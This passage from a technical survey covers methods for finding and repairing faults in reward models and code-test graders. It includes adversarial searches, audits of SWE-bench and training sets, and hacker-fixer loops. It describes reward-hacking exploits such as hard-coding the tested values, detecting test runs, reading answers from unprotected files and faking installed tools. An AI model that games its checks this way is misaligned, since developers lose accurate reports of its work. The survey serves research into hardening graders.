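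To save money, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini as the rewriter during the search, and the search seems to have adapted to it. Four candidates failed the test on the reward model's side. For three of them, GPT-5 mini's edits raised the score by more than 2 points, while the other two rewriters' edits raised it by less than 1. The largest gap was for long, dense bullet points in lists of video ideas, where GPT-5 mini's edits raised the score by 6.37 points and the others' raised it by 0.27 and 0.99. GPT-5 mini was probably changing something else that raised the score. Testing with other rewriters caught these cases, and using several during the search might have avoided them.

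### Whether repeated mutation helped

Wang and colleagues compared their search with best-of-N, which generates all its candidates in a single round and picks the best. Each method tested 320 candidates per topic. One version of the search ran for five rounds with four variations per survivor, and another ran for three rounds with eight.

To compare the results, they added up the strengths of the biases found, with a discount for similar ones:

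total = Σ R(A_i) · (1 − s_i)

The biases are in order of strength, and s_i is the similarity of bias i to the most similar one before it. If a search finds biases with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. If their similarity is 0, the total is 3.5. The discount keeps a search from scoring well by rewording one bias many times.

The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then best-of-N. But Wang and colleagues ran each method only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare. The longer searches retested surviving candidates on new prompts each round, whereas best-of-N chose from 320 candidates using a single batch of 32 prompts. With so many candidates and so few prompts, some will look strong by luck, so part of the longer searches' advantage may have come from repeated measurement rather than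 from mutation.

Best-of-N is also guided by scores, which it uses to propose the first candidates and to choose the final ones. The experiment shows at most that using the scores between rounds helps too.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the first step, proposing features from sampled responses, would detect a known bias. They chose three features: opening with a word such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used one reward model in both roles. When a response had the feature, they added a bonus to its score in one role and subtracted the same amount in the other, with random noise in both. The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

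If the language model names a feature even when the scores barely depend on it, it may be listing features that stand out in any response, such as headers and lists, rather than ones that explain the scores. The success rate was highest when a moderate share of the responses had the feature, and it dropped when nearly all or nearly none did. The sampled responses about politics essentially never had triple spaces, so the first step was very unlikely to propose them. This limitation is a better argument for mutation than the comparison with best-of-N.

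### Steering a response one token at a time

The REFORM method from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* searches for individual responses instead of descriptions. To find a bad response that scores too highly, it starts with a language model trained on preference data with the labels reversed, so that the model tends to write what people rejected. At each step, REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens and chooses the one that maximizes

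r(x, text so far + token) + α · log π(token),

where π(token) is the probability that the language model gives the token and α sets how much that probability matters. Suppose α is 1 and there are three candidates:

| Token | Reward for the text so far | Probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.50 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

REFORM chooses C. Token B would raise the reward most, but it is so unlikely that it would probably make the text less natural.

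REFORM also looks for the opposite fault, a good response that scores too low, by steering a normally trained model toward low rewards. Both searches score unfinished responses with a reward model trained on finished ones. A partial response's score may not predict the finished response's score well, so REFORM checks the finished text. It counts a bad response as a fault only if it scores above the good response in the original pair, and a good response only if it scores below the bad one in that pair.

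The experiments used reward models trained on two sets of preference data about harmless responses. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the responses that the search found were still as harmful or harmless as intended. REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than random edits or prompting a language model to vary particular attributes. It was only about as effective as those simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, the kind of fault that a policy can exploit. When the search considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more of these bad responses, but the text was less readable.

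Even with five candidates, the search could produce strange text. In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack had capital letters scattered through its words and scored −1.21, while a response that complied scored 2.08. This ranking is wrong if the goal is harmlessness, but a policy would be unlikely to write such a refusal.

### Training a policy to find faults

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning as the search. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the reward model under test scores highly and another reward model scores very low. With R₁ for the score from the model under test and R₂ for the other score, the policy's reward is

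- R₁ − λ · R₂, if R₁ is above a threshold T
- R₁ minus a large penalty, otherwise.

T is the average score that the reward model under test gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. Adv-RM rescales both reward models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its objective resembles DeepXplore's without the coverage term, except that Adv-RM can write a new response instead of slightly altering an existing one.

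Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so lowering R₂ raises the policy's reward much more than raising R₁ by the same amount. Suppose λ is 10 and T is 0. A response with R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = −2 earns 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. One with R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 0.5 earns 2 − 5 = −3, even though the model under test scores it higher. If the two scores had equal weight, the policy could do well with responses that both models score highly but by different amounts. As they removed parts of the method in a synthetic test, the success rate fell from 93% to 73% without a final filter, to 16% with equal weights, and to zero without the threshold.

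They attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the policy's response to another response but the evaluator preferred the other.

| Reward model under test | Human evaluators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human evaluators found that replacing words with synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, and that training a policy on the reward model's score alone succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. The policy was trained for three times as long as the run that gave the best results. Nothing in this training required the responses to be bad, and Bukharin and colleagues found that it often produced good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

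The faults differed between reward models. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. People can easily see that these responses are bad, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful, while human evaluators confirmed 83%. If Bukharin and colleagues had relied on Llama alone, they would have concluded that this reward model was fairly robust.

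Adv-RM can miss a fault if both reward models share it, but the models need not be very different. In the synthetic test, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, and a larger reward model stood in for human judgment. Adv-RM still succeeded on all 128 test prompts, even when success required the larger model to give the response an exceptionally low score. DeepXplore had found no disagreements between digit classifiers whose training data was nearly identical. Adv-RM may have done better because it can write text unlike anything in the training data, where training does little to make even similar models agree.

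Disagreement was also more informative about Adv-RM's responses. Its correlation with quality was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse response. On ordinary responses, the correlation was only −0.05. A tester should therefore focus on extreme disagreements and give little weight to small ones.

### Retraining on the finds

Developers add the examples found by the search to the training data with the correct ranking and retrain the reward model, because it has no faulty line of code to fix.

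REFORM generates variants for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, on the grounds that these pairs influence training most. It keeps the variants that reverse the ranking and retrains the model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. The new pairs enlarged the two datasets by about 10%. The 2026 version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. The tests added needless length to responses, or capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words.

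Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the model made about three more errors on the first and nine more on the second. Continuing to train the existing model on the new pairs alone reduced accuracy on the second dataset to about 52%, barely better than guessing. Nobody checked the new pairs by hand, so if a supposedly good variant was bad, retraining taught the reward model to prefer it.

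Bukharin and colleagues added only about 1,000 pairs, in each of which a response found by Adv-RM was labeled worse than an ordinary one. Adding more made the final policy worse, perhaps because the responses Adv-RM found were too similar to each other. They then attacked the retrained model, added the newly found responses and trained again. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer succeeded.

The researchers also trained policies with the retrained reward models. With the usual reward model, a policy improves for a while and then gets worse as it learns to exploit the model's faults. With Adv-RM's reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. Its peak quality in the synthetic test was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was longer training before reward hacking set in. The full process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary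 training.

The reward model may still have had faults that the further attacks missed, since image classifiers retrained on one method's adversarial examples still failed on another's. The longer training runs are better evidence of robustness, because those policies were not copying Adv-RM's attacks.

Some of the benefit of retraining may come from having more data, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. To check an explanation, they added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They used the explanations that passed both checks as examples of good explanations in further training. On one reward model, the share of explanations that passed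 rose from 32% to 48%.

From these explanations, they picked out six likely biases, such as padding and repeating the user's own details. They inserted the biases into rejected responses and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of general preference pairs. These are the scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking:

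| Reward model | Original | With general data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

General data accounted for 60% to 71% of each improvement. Targeted data still did better in every case, but comparing it only with the original model would have made the finds look more than twice as valuable as they were.

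The same approach can work for AI judges. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found that an automated search could get AI judges to accept wrong answers. They retrained a judge on what the search found, and it kept working when it graded another model's training.

### Scoring every one-token response

If the set of possible responses is small enough, a tester can score all of them and needs no feedback signal. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

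At 500 responses a second, the speed AFL++'s documentation recommends, scoring all 128,000 single-token responses would take about four minutes. Scoring every two-token response would take just over a year, and every three-token response more than 130,000 years. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues therefore had to go back to searching, using gradients to choose which tokens to replace.

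Two models from the same developer gave different rankings. One put "LOVE" first and had mostly slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest tokens were fragments of computer code. Both also put words for minority groups near the bottom. The second model scored "homosexuals" below every other token except one piece of code. The word isn't a sensible answer to the question, but thousands of meaningless fragments scored higher. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

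Scoring everything also reveals patterns that a search for extreme cases would miss. Many of the models gave higher scores to more common words. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models even after allowing for how positive or negative each word was. Such a model might push a policy trained on it toward common words for no good reason.

Trying every input removes the need for a feedback signal, but testers still need an oracle because a complete list of scores doesn't show which ones are wrong. As an outside standard, Christian and colleagues used data from a website where more than 12,000 people had compared pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia.

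### The missing comparison and the limits of a judge

None of these studies compares score guidance with coverage guidance using equal compute. Wang and colleagues compare different numbers of rounds, REFORM compares its method with random edits and prompting, and Adv-RM compares its method with synonym replacement, style changes and longer training. Adv-RM also trains a policy before its first attack, while synonym replacement needs no training. The closest evidence is still Wen and colleagues' experiment on other systems, where choosing inputs by how close they were to causing a mistake beat TensorFuzz-style feedback. A similar test on reward models would give both methods the same mutations and the same number of scores, and have people check what each method found.

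A search guided by a judge can also exploit the judge's faults. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case from 2024, in which Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that made a language model respond unsafely. They used a reward model's estimate of how unsafe each response was to decide which prompts to keep. The search found such prompts, but it also found prompts whose safe responses the reward model mistook for unsafe. Samvelyan and colleagues switched to a judge that compared responses with each other, which was harder to fool.

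Wang and colleagues' search is open to the same error. It looks for features that raise the reward model's score but lower the judge's rating, so it can also pick out features that the judge is wrong to penalize. A person can remove these false biases at the end, as Wang and colleagues did, but can't recover the real biases that the search discarded along the way. For example, if the judge and the reward models both rate blunt wrong answers above hedged ones, J(A) will be above 0.5 for bluntness, and the search will not count bluntness as a bias however much it raises the reward model's score.

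## Audits of test suites used as graders

When a test suite grades code, its input is a program. A tester can look for gaps by writing new tests and running them on programs the suite has accepted, or by writing wrong programs and checking which ones it accepts. Researchers have tried both on benchmarks and training tasks that AI developers use. Unlike in the planted-bug experiments, nobody knew in advance where the faults were, and there was no strict version of the grader to compare with. But most of these tasks come with a reference solution, which can serve as one side of a differential test.

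### EvalPlus and its successors

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, with an average of 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus that extends these tests by fuzzing:

1. Show ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and ask for difficult inputs. About 30 per task form the seed corpus.
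2. Pick a stored input at random and mutate it according to its type. A whole number goes up or down by one, a list loses or repeats an item, and a string loses or repeats a part.
3. If the task allows the new input, add it to the corpus. A function defined only for positive numbers should not receive −3, for example.
4. Run the reference solution and the program being graded on every input. If their outputs differ, the program fails.

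Step 3 keeps every valid input, whether or not it runs new code, so EvalPlus is closer to blind mutation than to AFL. It raised the average number of tests per task to 764. One ChatGPT program was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but it sorted them and then converted them to a set, which can lose the order. The program passed HumanEval's tests and failed the extended ones.

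GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the reference solutions and compared them with the originals, which exposed defects in 18 of the originals. One treated December 31, 1999 as an invalid date. A grader that relied on a reference with a bug like that would fail correct programs.

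Later work moved to SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a real issue in a large Python project. Each task comes with a reference fix, called the gold patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new tests for two subsets of the benchmark and ran them on patches that coding agents had submitted. When a patch and the gold patch behaved differently, two of the researchers checked the case by hand. The team found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing. The new tests exposed 262 of these patches. The team found the rest by repairing another part of the grader, the code that reads results from the test log.

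### An oracle for attacks on test suites

When an audit attacks a test suite, a patch that passes may be correct. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked for this by running each patch beside the gold patch. The audit used 49 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the tests to pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, with a warning not to submit that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran the 127 that it was fairly confident in.

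The oracle works as follows:

1. Run the task's tests on the patch and discard it if it fails.
2. Compare its text with the gold patch, ignoring spacing, comments and one trivial difference in wording. If they match, the patch is not an exploit.
3. Have a language model write a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and mark the inputs that the issue describes.
4. Run the script twice on the gold patch and drop any input whose result varies. Then run it on the attacker's patch.
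5. If the two patches give different results on any remaining input, count the attacker's patch as an exploit and the task as hackable.

Suppose an issue requires a function to return the number of days in February of any year, and the only test uses 2023. A patch that always returns 28 passes, but it is an exploit because the gold patch returns 29 for 2024. A patch that uses a lookup table instead of a formula is not an exploit, because it behaves the same as the gold patch. A patch that gets every year right but gives a different error message from the gold patch for the year "abc" still counts as an exploit, even though the issue doesn't specify error messages.

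Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks. On three of them, every passing patch was the gold fix, sometimes with a trivial change, which left 11 hackable tasks. The exploits included patches that handled only the names or values in the tests, and patches that checked whether a test was running. The rate depends on how strict the definition is:

| Condition for counting a task | Tasks, out of 49 |
|---|---|
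| A patch passes the tests | 14 (28.6%) |
| It also behaves differently from the gold patch | 11 (22.4%) |
| A person who read the patch also considered it a hack | 8 (16.3%) |
| The difference appears on an input the issue states | 4 (8.2%) |

Rajan uses the second row as the main figure. The last row is safer evidence of wrong patches, since the gold patch may be only one of several acceptable solutions. But a script with 6 to 12 inputs can miss differences, so both counts may omit some exploits.

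### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with part of the gold patch in the prompt and three times without it. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over the three runs in each condition.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on a stated input |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
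| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

With the same tests, changing the attacker more than doubled the rate, and then hiding the gold patch cut it by almost half. More attempts also raise the rate. The three runs in the middle row found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, but 35 tasks (71%) were hackable in at least one run.

A perfect attacker would push the hackability rate close to 100% for almost any test suite. If a suite checks a fixed list of inputs, some program returns the expected answers for those inputs and does nothing useful for any others. The rate therefore measures how easily a particular attacker finds such a program, much as the number of crashes a fuzzer finds in an hour depends on the fuzzer as well as the software. A developer can use the rate to compare two sets of tasks only if the attacker, the information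 it has and the number of attempts are the same for both.

The 57.8% is probably too high as a prediction of what a policy will do in training, because a policy doesn't normally see the gold patch or the hidden tests, and nobody asks it to cheat. But it gets far more than three attempts, and the reward reinforces whatever passes.

Hiding the gold patch also made it more important to compare passing patches with it, because an audit that counted every pass would have reported correct fixes as exploits. Without the excerpt, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches were the gold fix, compared with 6 of 141 when the model could see what to avoid. The model may have remembered fixes from a public benchmark, or the correct fix may have been the shortest patch that passed.

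Rajan then checked whether other models pass the hackable tasks unusually often, which could mean that weak tests inflate their scores. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had passed with any patch, right or wrong. Most of the correlation therefore arises because different models tend to pass the same tasks. Pooling the three runs left some evidence of an extra effect from weak tests (p = 0.014), which Rajan describes as modest.

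### Rewarded patches in training data

An attack shows what a test suite would accept. Rajan also examined patches that tests had already accepted and that developers had then used to train a model. The SWE-smith project creates coding tasks by inserting bugs into working software. Its developers released 5,016 records of an agent solving such tasks, all kept because the final patch passed the tests, and trained a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B on them.

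Rajan took one patch per task from 12 of the software projects, leaving out patches identical to the reference fix, and got usable results for 873 patches.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The first two rows come from running the code. The third is the judgment of a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read each of the 169 cases and called 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Harmless differences included the order of results, their formatting and the values of random draws. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. So the 19.4% includes many patches that were correctly rewarded.

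The review could only remove cases from the 169, so the 6.9% leaves out any wrong fix that the scripts missed. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the same cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and called another 32 wrong. The rate is 6.4% if both models must call a fix wrong, and 10.5% if one is enough.

No person labeled any of these cases. Both reviewers came from the same model family as the model that wrote the scripts, so they may share blind spots. Kohli's nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones, even though they came from seven families. Human labels for a random sample of the 169 would do more to establish the rate than another model's review.

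Two other training sets had lower figures. In R2E-Gym, 16.7% of the patches Rajan tested differed on a case the issue describes, and 5.4% were judged wrong in the first review. In Open-SWE-Traces, released by Nvidia, 2.3% were judged wrong in the reviews. Rajan used a stricter review for the Nvidia data, so its figure is only roughly comparable with the others.

### When a difference counts as an error

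Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, reached a much higher figure with a similar method. They audited 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and rejected 34.4% of them. For each submission, a language model lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for the ones it suspects the program violates. A submission counts as wrong if some test

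- checks a requirement of the task,
- passes on the reference solution, and
- fails on the submission.

The second condition catches tests with a wrong expectation. The first is meant to prevent a problem with Rajan's scripts, where the reference also contains choices the task left open, such as the wording of an error message. A second model reviews each test to decide whether the task requires the behavior.

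The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software projects, though the second figure comes from 28 submissions to two tasks. The rate was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark with handwritten tests designed to accept any correct solution. Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

Most of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as an error. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement that the task states. That is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%, though the two audits covered different submissions, so the similarity could be partly coincidence. Two models then screened Rajan's 542 patches and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter review of those 47 confirmed 12 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan's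 final figure is a deliberate lower bound, and the true rate could be anywhere in a wide range above it.

### Repairs that reject correct work

After an audit finds an exploit, developers can repair the test suite by adding a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests and ran each one on the gold patch first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. Those that Rajan examined had simple bugs, such as a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Adding one of these tests to a training task would be worse than leaving the test suite unchanged, because a policy would get no reward for the correct fix.

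Rajan also had an AI judge read the tests and decide whether each would block its exploit. Over four versions of the procedure, the judge said yes 92 times. Running the tests gave these results:

| Result | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| Passes on the gold patch and fails on the exploit | 31 |
| Fails on the gold patch | 14 |
| Passes on both | 16 |
| No clear result | 31 |

The judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases with a clear result. Discarding tests that failed on the gold patch beforehand helped, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases. Without that check, it reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

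The audit's own code also had a bug. Three of the four versions read the attacker's patches from a file that a later run had overwritten, so most of their tests targeted the wrong exploits. The code raised no error, and Rajan noticed the problem only after running the tests on the verified patches.

Repair works much better when tests are selected by running the code. By the November 2026 version of the audit, Rajan had confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and, for 290 of them, had a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails. Each test blocks one known wrong fix, but a different wrong fix might still pass.

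Manual repairs also leave gaps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a benchmark of 731 tasks and repaired or retired 480 of them. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks with Sonnet 5.5 and found exploits for 23.

Replacing the whole grader with a generated one tends to make grading too strict. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes verifiers without seeing a reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, these verifiers rejected 89% of the wrong results derived from the reference but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions themselves. The official graders that the team audited were more often too lenient.

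### Attacking and repairing in a loop

On command-line tasks, an agent can install software, edit files and start programs, so it can cheat in more ways than by writing a bad patch. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three models attack 1,968 such tasks from five benchmarks. The attackers saw only the task description and an instruction to find a shortcut. They hacked 323 tasks, or 16%. The exploits included reading an answer from an unprotected file, faking an installed program and replacing a tool whose output the tests relied on.

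These tasks often have many valid end results, so comparing them directly with the reference is harder. Zhong and colleagues used an AI judge to separate cheating from real solutions, which labeled 3,632 of 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. They checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. That is more human checking than Rajan's audit of training data had, but it couldn't reveal hacks that the judge had mistaken for real solutions.

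The number of tasks counted as hackable has changed. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released the same 3,632 attempts and listed them as covering 331 tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later counted 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. The benchmarks overlap, and the papers probably handled duplicate tasks differently.

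Zhong and colleagues repair the tasks by running three language models in a loop. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the verifier to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the new verifier still accepts a real solution. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, because many tasks have several unrelated weaknesses. One task, which called for a virtual display, had three.

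On KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of a stronger attacker from 76% to 0%. But the solver had been replaced by a static reference solution that didn't use the standard method of submitting a program. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, so the final verifier rejected every honest attempt. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defenses, 98% of honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed. As with Ray's strict verifiers, an attack success rate of 0% is not very informative without the acceptance rate for honest work.

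Zeng and colleagues improved the loop and tested it on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. They first moved the verifier to a separate machine environment that the agent can't modify. They also required each repair to accept a collection of known good solutions and a fresh honest one. These are the success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that ran the loop:

| State of the tasks | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
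|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate verifier | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate verifier and loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| The same, without checking repairs | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

The last row has the lowest attack rates, but it also loses a fifth of the honest successes. In the third row, the attack rate on the same repaired tasks is 12.1% or 63.1%, depending on whether the attacker can read the verifier.

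Letting the hacker in the loop read the verifier also mattered. Without that access, the loop produced verifiers that Opus 5 could still beat 91.2% of the time when it could read the code. The full loop cost an average of $1.45 per task, so price is unlikely to deter developers. However, a loop can repair only the flaws its hacker finds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited the tasks beforehand but still merged 305 fixes to 114 task repositories during the run.

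### How close these audits are to fuzzing

Like a fuzzer, Rajan's attack generates inputs for the grader, runs them, and compares the behavior with a trusted reference. It uses far fewer inputs, though. A language model wrote 127 patches for 49 tasks, whereas AFL might run several hundred inputs a second. Randomly mutated patches would rarely compile and even more rarely pass the tests, so a few targeted patches are probably a better use of the time.

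The attack also has no feedback signal, since whether one patch passes or fails doesn't influence the next. The hacker-fixer loop does have feedback, because a hacker that fails can read its earlier attempts before trying again. Neither uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep, and it isn't obvious how they could. The inputs are themselves code, so almost any new patch would run lines that no earlier patch had run, and an AFL-style fuzzer would keep nearly all of them.

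Coverage makes more sense for writing tests, where it can show which parts of a solution the tests never run. Liu and colleagues measured how useful it is by shrinking their extended test suite. Each middle row of this table shows the original tests plus just enough new ones to match the full suite on one measure.

| Tests used | Average per task | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|
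| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Same branch coverage as the full suite | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Same planted bugs caught | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Same wrong programs from other models caught | about 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The full suite lowered GPT-4's score by 12.2 points. The tests chosen for coverage accounted for 2.4 of those points, and those chosen for catching other models' wrong programs accounted for 9.7. The second set is larger, which explains part of its advantage. But adding fewer than two tests per task was enough to match the full suite's coverage, so the original tests must already have run most of the code, and they missed errors in lines they ran.

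*SWE-ABS* (2026) found the same pattern on larger tasks. Adding tests for code that no test had reached helped modestly, while adding tests designed to reject subtly wrong versions of the solution helped much more. Yao and colleagues use branch coverage in their audit to point a language model to code in a submission that the official tests never ran, but they still use the reference solution to determine whether a test is valid.

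Simple mutation without a language model can also find faults in these graders, if it starts from a gold patch. Zhang and colleagues took the gold patches for 106 DeepSWE tasks and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 tasks (34%), at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. Rajan's attack with Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for only 9 of 112 tasks on a version of the same benchmark. The two counts aren't equivalent, because a removed block may have been optional, and Rajan required a failed test as proof. But an honest policy could also easily submit an incomplete fix by mistake.

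Rajan tried something similar on 40 scientific tasks by scaling, shuffling or corrupting the contents of the correct output files. Five graders accepted a wrong result. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum of each table, so it gave full marks when other values were missing. Sonnet 5.5's attacks had not found an exploit for any of the five.

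## Training experiments: whether faults found beforehand are the ones that matter

Audits like Rajan's measure how easily an attacker can find a fault in a grader. A fault harms training only if the policy writes responses that trigger it and the reward then makes those responses more common. Ray's simulated optimizers had no neural policy, so they couldn't test this. Bukharin and colleagues trained real policies and found that they improved for longer when Adv-RM had repaired the reward model, but the study didn't trace the effect of particular faults.

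After a fuzzing run, the developer has a list of faults but doesn't know whether they would damage training or how many others the run missed.

### Training with leaky tests

Rajan had called for training on faulty tests and on repaired ones with the same compute, then comparing the results. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and the EvalPlus project has generated about 105 more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps. In five runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests. Five other runs were identical except that the program had to pass the extra tests instead.

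Zhang fixed the number of runs and the hypothesis to reject in advance. The hypothesis was that training on the original tests lowers scores on new tasks by at least 1.5 percentage points. To measure any drop, Zhang had every trained model write eight programs for each of 292 held-out tasks and scored all the programs with the extra tests.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out advantage of training on the extra tests | 0.20 points |
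| 90% confidence interval | −0.42 to +0.74 points |
| Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) | 0.75 points |
| Loss that Zhang set out to rule out | 1.5 points |
| Additional training reward from the original tests | 8.37 points |

The upper bound is half the margin, so the experiment rejects a loss of 1.5 points. Five other ways of calculating the bound also put it below 1.5, and the conclusion was the same for two other small models. However, the leak inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, so a developer who looked only at that reward would have overestimated the model.

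The leak may still have done harm. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 0.7 points, and Zhang warns that five runs can't reliably detect a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. Those are large amounts here, because the training itself raised the pass rate by only about 2 points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others). A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The result is also weak evidence about larger models or longer tasks.

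The extra tests were an imperfect standard too. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The second group of runs therefore got no reward for some correct programs, which may have limited how much it improved and made the leak look less harmful than it was. But scoring the held-out programs with extra tests probably favored this group, because it had trained on such tests.

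An average can also hide damage to particular tasks. Training on the extra tests had a 1.60-point advantage on the 47 held-out tasks with leaky tests, compared with 0.03 points on the 81 MBPP tasks where Zhang had found no leak. But Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for most of the difference, and one of the other models showed the opposite pattern.

### Mistakes the model already made

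Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and recorded what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit predicted where false positives would occur in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half the false positives.

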